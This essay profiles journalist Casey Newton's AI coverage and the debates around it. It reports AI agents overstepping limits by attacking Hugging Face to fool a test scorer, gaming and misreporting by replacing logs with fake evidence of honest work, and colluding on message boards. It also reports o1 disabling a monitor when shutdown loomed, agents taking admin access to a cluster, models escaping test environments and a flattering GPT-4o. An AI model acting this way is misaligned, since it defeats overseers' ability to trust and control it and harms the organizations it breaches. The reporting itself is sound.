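On August 31, after two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the incident, Newton wrote in Platformer that he had been wrong about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Like most people, he had believed they were trying to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to get the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information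 that would help them fool it.

Other findings alarmed him more. Agents coordinated on message boards, and some volunteered to end their own runs early for the benefit of the group. Agents also repeatedly tried, mostly without success, to replace the logs of their actions with evidence of honest work. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human to misconduct, but none in which it did. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, itself an OpenAI model, to help analyze the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

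Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Newton quotes her judgment that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which would begin with agents taking over the AI company itself. She thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside a lab. Newton took this seriously, partly because OpenAI had disclosed that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters in July. He gave no probability of his own, but he wrote that models' capabilities had clearly "already advanced beyond our ability to understand and control them".

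He therefore returned to the idea of a slowdown, in a different form from 2023. In July, nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Newton urged readers to listen to an industry that was "begging for" a slowdown. He acknowledged that investors saw the campaign as an attempt by the leading companies to write rules in their own favor, but he thought the current pace might harm everyone else more than a slowdown would harm investors' portfolios.

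The attack by itself supports better containment as much as it supports slowing down. OpenAI had just announced changes to its infrastructure, testing and monitoring, which Newton called the least it could do. His argument for a slowdown needs two further points, and the column has some evidence for both. First, the problem is not confined to OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that no lab had a robust solution. Second, monitoring may get harder as models improve, and people need to be able to trust the logs to fix a failure. This makes extra time valuable, but Newton did not say how long a slowdown should last or how anyone would enforce it. His case depends heavily on the slowdown being "coordinated". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*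 is sceptical of one company slowing down alone but accepts that good plans for a global slowdown exist.

### When insiders sound the alarm

The next warnings came from OpenAI. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in text people could read, which gave researchers little insight into whether it might be hiding something. Pachocki published an essay about the risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. On September 8, in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, Newton (2026) called frontier labs "lousy messengers" but said it would be foolish to ignore them. Two days later, he repeated the reasons for distrust, writing that people can fairly accuse the companies of marketing, shifting blame and seeking rules that suit them.

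Just before that column went out, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Coxon's post drew 159 million views and Hubinger's drew 41 million, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). Newton admits that Coxon's post did not impress him at first. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account, Fortune (2026) reports, and Senator Ted Cruz called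 the risk "scary as hell".

Such a warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to give it if there were no danger. If a company would call its model frighteningly powerful either way, because that impresses investors, the public learns nothing about the danger from the description. An admission is more informative when the speaker loses something by making it. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that it had lost control of its agents, and Coxon gave up his job.

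Newton points out that Hubinger had been issuing warnings like this for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed and long before Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. He is therefore unlikely to be issuing them to promote the company. But since he already held this belief in 2022, he can't have drawn it from the events of 2026. Newton also observes that a sense of doom attracts people to Anthropic in the first place, so agreement among several of its researchers is weaker confirmation than the same agreement among strangers would be.

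Hubinger's statement about whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence is more useful than his estimate of more than 10 percent. He is unusually well placed to know whether there is a plan, and his answer embarrasses his employer. Nobody can check the estimate, and his sincerity does not make it accurate. But the best evidence, such as Hugging Face's account of the break-in and the METR report, does not depend on anyone's motives.

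Newton's conclusion that the warnings deserve attention survives this test, but the companies' preferred remedies may not, since a lab can be right about the danger and still propose rules that would hurt its rivals. In 2024, Newton complained that OpenAI's whistleblowers did not connect their alarm to particular decisions. By that standard, the lines he quotes from Coxon are also short on specifics, but the background had changed. The newsletter Interconnects makes much the same point less kindly, describing a fairly ordinary resignation that spread rapidly in a new environment because "fear sells".

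### What he wants from governments

Newton wants governments to take AI risk seriously, but he has been less definite about particular laws. California's legislature passed an early AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. By 2026 much of the argument had moved to Washington, where the Trump administration was trying to block most state regulation of AI. In May, Newton reported in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* that a moratorium on state laws looked less likely to pass than before. He criticized the administration's own policy, which he said had amounted to "let's see what happens", and called it dangerous negligence. He did not argue in that article against federal preemption itself.

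In the same column, Newton wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to attack software that officials had begun to discuss a government review of powerful models before release, an idea they had mocked under President Biden. He welcomed the change, though it came late. He also thought it reasonable to worry that the administration would use such a review to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favors from companies. He had already written about the government as a source of danger in Platformer's *The authoritarian AI crisis has arrived*, which covered the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the prospect of AI being used for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

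He is more supportive of international rules. He said he would welcome a shared strategy between the United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and Korea. In the summer, in Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*, he called Sam Altman's proposal for an international body to govern AI safety "sensible". He condemned political violence over AI as morally wrong in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026.

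Two bills in Congress go further than anything he has clearly endorsed. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Platformer reported the bill as a sign that lawmakers were taking an interest. The power to shut systems down would help only after someone noticed a problem, and OpenAI had taken days to notice.

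The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid companies to develop superintelligence and would temporarily pause advanced AI development. In his September 10 column, Newton wrote that Sanders was speaking "accurately" about companies losing control of their technology, and that it was fortunate some members of Congress recognized the risk. He described what the bill would do and doubted that Trump would sign it, but did not say whether he supported the ban. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said that month that the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election might be remote.

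Newton is less certain about jobs and machine consciousness. In the summer of 2026 he wrote in Platformer that there was no AI jobs crisis yet, with US unemployment steady at 4.3 percent, and that some chief executives blame AI for layoffs to please the stock market. But he saw reason to worry in a study of payroll data on 4.6 million workers, led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. It found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was shrinking by 3.8 percent a year, while employment in those jobs across all ages had shrunk by only 0.2 percent. Platformer also covered a conference on whether future systems could develop an inner life and how anyone would know. Newton thinks today's models are not sentient in the way a human being is. He added in July that a company probably won't care whether an AI system is sentient while the system is hacking its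 servers.

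## Is Newton too credulous about AI, or too close to the companies?

Newton's critics say he believes too much of what AI companies promise and dismisses the people who doubt it. Some add that he goes easy on executives because he needs them for interviews, and his fiancé's job at Anthropic raises a similar worry. The argument about credulity goes back mainly to an essay he published in December 2024. He turned out to be right that the technology would keep improving. But he described his opponents badly, and some of their objections didn't depend on how good the models would get.

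### The essay on AI skepticism

In late November 2024 Newton went to the Curve, a new conference in Berkeley for AI engineers, safety researchers, academics and former officials. He was struck most by how little their worries resembled those of the critics he read online. His Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published soon afterwards, sorts AI's critics into two camps. People outside the field, writing in newsletters and on social media, hold that AI "is fake and sucks". Newton agreed with the second camp, people who build or study the systems and believe that AI is "real and dangerous".

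Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry, and "AI" to mean generative AI and the large language models behind it. He pointed out that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users. Technology companies also planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure the next year. Newton admitted that the industry sometimes gets a whole sector wrong, as with crypto, but thought it was usually right. He was most persuaded by a file he kept of surprising uses of AI. An Australian bank had halved its customers' losses from scams, software had detected tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice, and persecuted Venezuelan journalists were delivering the news through digital avatars.

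He then set out the opposing case, which holds that language models predict text without understanding concepts as people do, and so cannot become superintelligent. On this view, making them bigger brings diminishing returns, their limits are permanent, and Silicon Valley will probably never recover its investment. Newton added that language models would therefore soon fade like NFTs, the digital collectibles of the crypto boom, though he said skeptics rarely state this conclusion. He associated the view with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University who had sold a machine learning company to Uber. Newton conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said his arguments lend academic credentials to people who do.

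Newton's main complaint was that skeptics focus on what AI does badly now while engineers keep extending what it can do. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's absurd solutions to everyday problems, yet GPT-4 answered the same prompts correctly. Marcus replied by email that developers often train new models on the examples he has published, and that the models then fail on slight variations. He also warned against extrapolating from past growth: "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't". He was sure AI would improve, but thought generative AI would probably need more than extra data and computing power.

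As evidence that AI is dangerous, Newton cited Amazon's chief security officer, who said that attempted attacks on the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. He also cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, which tried to switch off a monitoring mechanism in 5 percent of cases when it had been led to expect a shutdown. Neither figure is strong evidence, because the Amazon count does not separate attacks that used AI from the rest, and OpenAI, as Newton noted, had given o1 free rein to be devious. But his practical point, that people who expect AI to collapse within months will not prepare for it to keep getting stronger, does not depend on either figure.

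### What the critics answered

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, objecting above all to the view that Newton had "come to associate" with him. He had told Newton by email that artificial general intelligence would arrive but would need new ideas, and he expected language models to survive as one tool among many. Newton quoted Marcus's prediction that generative AI would "soon flame out", so he had some basis for the comparison with NFTs. But he first attributed a cruder position to Marcus and corrected it only much further down in the essay, where he reported that Marcus believes powerful AI is coming.

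Marcus agreed with parts of the essay. Like Newton, he wanted a dedicated AI regulator, and he thought that even a 5 percent chance of being wrong about diminishing returns was reason to prepare immediately. But he rejected the choice between "fake" and "dangerous", because a stupid or overrated system can do great harm. A model that can't tell fact from falsehood is useful for propaganda, and a biased one can discriminate against job applicants. Newton's later writing about a version of GPT-4o that flattered users supports Marcus's point, because a defect made that model harmful.

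Marcus also suspected that some of the uses on Newton's list came from specialized systems that had little to do with chatbots. If so, they are weak evidence about whether the enormous investment in generative AI will pay off, which was the point in dispute.

Newton responded on Bluesky and in a column for subscribers, Platformer's *What I learned from the "AI is fake and sucks" debate*. David Karpf wrote in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* that Newton still thought his framing was fair and that the skeptics were kidding themselves. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus complained that Newton had now also accused skeptics of intellectual dishonesty. He wrote that no serious skeptic denied the rapid progress of 2020 to 2022. He claimed that gains had since become smaller, not that they had stopped. On one benchmark, for example, Google's Gemini 2 had scored 35.1,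 up from its predecessor's 34.3, and the chief executives of Microsoft and Google had both said that further progress would probably take new breakthroughs.

Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, is generally a fan of Newton's reporting. He accepted that skeptics had been slow to admit how much the models had improved, but thought Newton judged the skeptics' failed predictions more strictly than those made by people selling AI. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medicine should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Elon Musk has promised self-driving cars for more than a decade. Karpf would give powerful forecasters less leeway, since an executive's prediction can attract billions of dollars or block a rival public project even if it never comes true.

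Karpf also described a danger that Newton's two camps leave out. Police departments spent millions on ShotSpotter, a system that is supposed to locate gunfire by sound. Early coverage debated whether such surveillance was desirable, but the more immediate problem was that the system made too many mistakes. An audit eventually found that it was wasting New York officers' time. Karpf fears that hospitals, courts and armies will likewise adopt AI before it is reliable. People who warn about this think AI is real, and dangerous because it does not work as advertised.

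Other critics focused more on money and power than on the technology. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*, argued that Newton's test of whether AI is real ignores finances, harms and political economy. Counting users does not explain why a company offers a product or how it fits the company's business. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, added that treating superintelligence as a serious prospect steers regulation in the industry's favor, and that Sam Altman promoted the idea for this reason.

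Marx also brought up crypto. In 2021 Newton wondered whether crypto's skeptics had just reached an age when they no longer wanted to understand new technology. In January 2024 he said on Hard Fork that he deeply regretted trying to keep an open mind about crypto, because what he wrote had been irrelevant at best and, at worst, about things people lost a lot of money on. Newton has therefore misjudged skeptics before, but that doesn't show that skeptics are right about AI, which had far more everyday users by 2024 than crypto ever had.

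In his reply to critics, Newton pointed to his reporting on deepfakes and other drawbacks of AI. Marx acknowledged that Newton does not tell people to ignore present harms. But by Marx's account, Newton did not address in that reply the argument about who benefits when regulators focus on superintelligence.

Benjamin Riley tested Newton's categories by looking for skeptics who fit them. Cognitive Resonance's *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* sorts skeptics into eight groups, among them cognitive scientists, artists, teachers and scholars of technology and oppression, and gives Marcus a ninth category to himself. Riley found that only one group, a "neo-Luddite" wing that includes the writer Ed Zitron, came close to thinking AI is fake. When he pressed Newton on Bluesky to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton named only Zitron and the newsletter Pivot to AI, both from that wing. Newton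 had mistaken a real but small group for the whole movement. This criticism is hard to answer because it holds however the technology develops.

Zitron is the harshest of the critics. In a text reposted under the title *I feel that there is a massive double standard*, he calls Roose and Newton two of the "most notable boosters" of AI. In a passage that Marcus quotes, he accuses Newton of repeating Mark Zuckerberg's claims about the metaverse to keep his access to Zuckerberg. Newton is hostile to Zitron too, and Longreads (2025) described what he told Wired about Zitron as one of the most vitriolic quotes its reviewer had ever read in a profile. That profile, *THE MANY SIDES OF Ed Zitron* (Craggs, 2026), also points out that Zitron runs a public relations firm with AI companies among its clients, so both men have ties to the industry.

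### Who was right about the technology

Two years later, the prediction that language models would soon stall has failed. Marcus had listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving. According to a summary on Longreads, Rivka Galchen's November 2026 article in The New Yorker is about AI solving problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Marcus attributed earlier successes to models having seen the published examples in training, but that cannot explain these results, because nobody had solved the problems before. The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence against the prediction, though of a more worrying kind.

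Marcus's narrower claim, that generative AI would probably improve only if developers added something to data and computing power, has held up better. Karpf agreed with him as early as December 2024, when OpenAI's next big model was reportedly late and the company was promoting o1, which it had built to reason through problems. Newton was right that the most capable AI would keep improving, but Marcus may have been right that more data and computing power would not be enough.

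Zitron's predictions have a much weaker record. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* recalls that he asked in March 2024 whether the world had reached "Peak AI" and repeatedly predicted that generative AI would not and could not get much better. Luu checked a longer list in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Zitron called Meta a dying company in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22 percent in 2025, to $201 billion, and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. He also said that Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job, and Gemini reached 750 million. The list is not a random sample, because Luu had ChatGPT suggest the predictions and then read the original posts, but Zitron had expressed extreme confidence in several of the predictions that failed.

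These figures do not prove that AI pays for itself. Meta and Google have other large businesses, and having users is not the same as making a profit. Marcus noted in 2024 that OpenAI did not expect to make money before 2029, so it is too early to know whether AI will sustain the profitable industry in Newton's definition. Luu points out that even if OpenAI and Anthropic went bankrupt, existing models would go on changing people's work, and the failure would mostly change who got rich.

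Newton has moved toward a similar position. He takes the bubble for granted in the title of his 2026 Platformer column, *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, and the subtitle is "Think railroads, not crypto." Many investors in nineteenth-century railroads lost their money, but the tracks stayed in use. If AI is like that, Zitron could be right about a crash and still be wrong about the technology. The comparison also weakens one of Newton's arguments from 2024, since heavy spending during a bubble is a poor sign of real value.

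Better models would not resolve the objections about labor and power. Even if an AI system can replace a lawyer well, there is still the question of who keeps the savings, and a more capable system may give its owner more influence over the rules. Progress could in principle remove Karpf's worry about unreliable products, but only if institutions wait until the products work before adopting them.

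Newton has since written about several of these subjects, including jobs, lonely users and state surveillance. His description of the skeptics has also improved. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* quotes the two hosts on public anxiety about job losses, harm to children and data centers that arrive with little chance for residents to comment. Their new definition of a skeptic is much closer to what Marcus says. But they also apply it to Emily Bender, whom Riley places among scholars concerned with power and oppression, and the definition leaves out her political criticism.

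### Money, family and access

Newton prominently discloses his most serious conflict of interest. He announced on Hard Fork in February 2026 that he was engaged and that his fiancé works for Anthropic, according to *Casey Newton*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. His AI columns open with a disclosure that links to a longer ethics statement. When he wrote about Coxon's resignation in September, Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and preparing to go public. An employee may gain a great deal from a successful offering, so Newton's tie to the company could be financial as well as personal, and disclosing it does not remove the conflict.

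At Hard Fork, Newton also had a conflict of interest that could have biased him against OpenAI, because The New York Times, which owned the show, was suing the company over the use of its articles. The hosts disclosed the lawsuit to listeners, and the conflict ended for Newton when he left. He and Roose own Machine Gods, and its known outside funder, the Tarbell Center, supports journalism and does not build AI. The show still depends on the industry for guests. NPR advertised it partly as a way for public radio audiences to hear from "the leaders actively shaping the future of technology".

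Access can make a reporter gentle, but it can also provide material to use against a source later. Newton used such material against Altman in 2024, when he contrasted ChatGPT's flirtatious new voice with Altman's earlier assurance about romantic companions. When Newton got the facts wrong in the Scarlett Johansson dispute, his mistake made OpenAI look worse than it deserved.

His coverage of Altman's firing fits the critics' suspicion better. He had interviewed Altman two days before the firing, and he judged the directors harshly both at the time and in 2025, although he thought they had been right to worry. But Hard Fork later let Ronan Farrow discuss his investigation of Altman, which hosts eager to protect their access would have had reason to avoid.

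One listener made a more specific complaint in a comment below Marcus's second reply. In May 2023 the hosts rode in a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and according to the comment it drove erratically and nearly had an accident. They then interviewed Cruise's chief executive in the same episode without asking about the incident. This is a single hostile account, but failing to ask about something the interviewer had just seen is the kind of lapse that would support the charge.

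Newton may also draw on too narrow a range of sources. Read's *the ai backlash backlash* treats the 2024 essay as an early sign of a reaction against AI's critics. The Columbia Journalism Review, or CJR, groups it with later warnings by Roose and by the Times columnist Ezra Klein, who said that people from AI labs and government kept telling him artificial general intelligence was about to arrive. If these journalists are listening to many of the same insiders, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Newton came up with his two camps after a conference he found one-sided, where he heard nobody argue for going faster. Marx doubted that anyone there would have described AI as a project for concentrating power.

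### Anthropic compared with OpenAI

Newton has written far more critically about OpenAI than about Anthropic. Much of the difference is because OpenAI gave him more to criticize, including the crisis over Altman's firing and the attack on Hugging Face. By September 2026 the attack had led to a Senate inquiry, whose chairman, Josh Hawley, called OpenAI's handling of the attack "reckless".

The September column on Coxon is a better test, because Anthropic was the company under accusation. Newton printed Coxon's accusations and Hubinger's admission about alignment, and reported that Anthropic's models had broken out of their test environments and compromised at least three organizations. A reporter trying to protect the company would hardly have put all this in one column. But he mentioned the break-ins only briefly, though he had given whole columns to the Hugging Face attack. He also presented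 Anthropic's founders much as they present themselves, as people who left OpenAI because it gave safety too little attention, and did not ask whether their own company had given it enough.

Newton wrote in the same column that his initial indifference to Coxon's post showed something about "the bubble I inhabit". The post repeated what OpenAI's researchers had just been saying. Coxon was also not the first to leave Anthropic over safety, as another safety researcher had quit in February to study poetry.

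This could be a sign of favoritism toward his fiancé's employer, but familiarity explains it at least as well. Newton had heard so many insiders predict catastrophe that another prediction did not seem newsworthy to him. That is also a drawback of being close to the industry, and disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reduce it. He noticed the mistake within days and told his readers.
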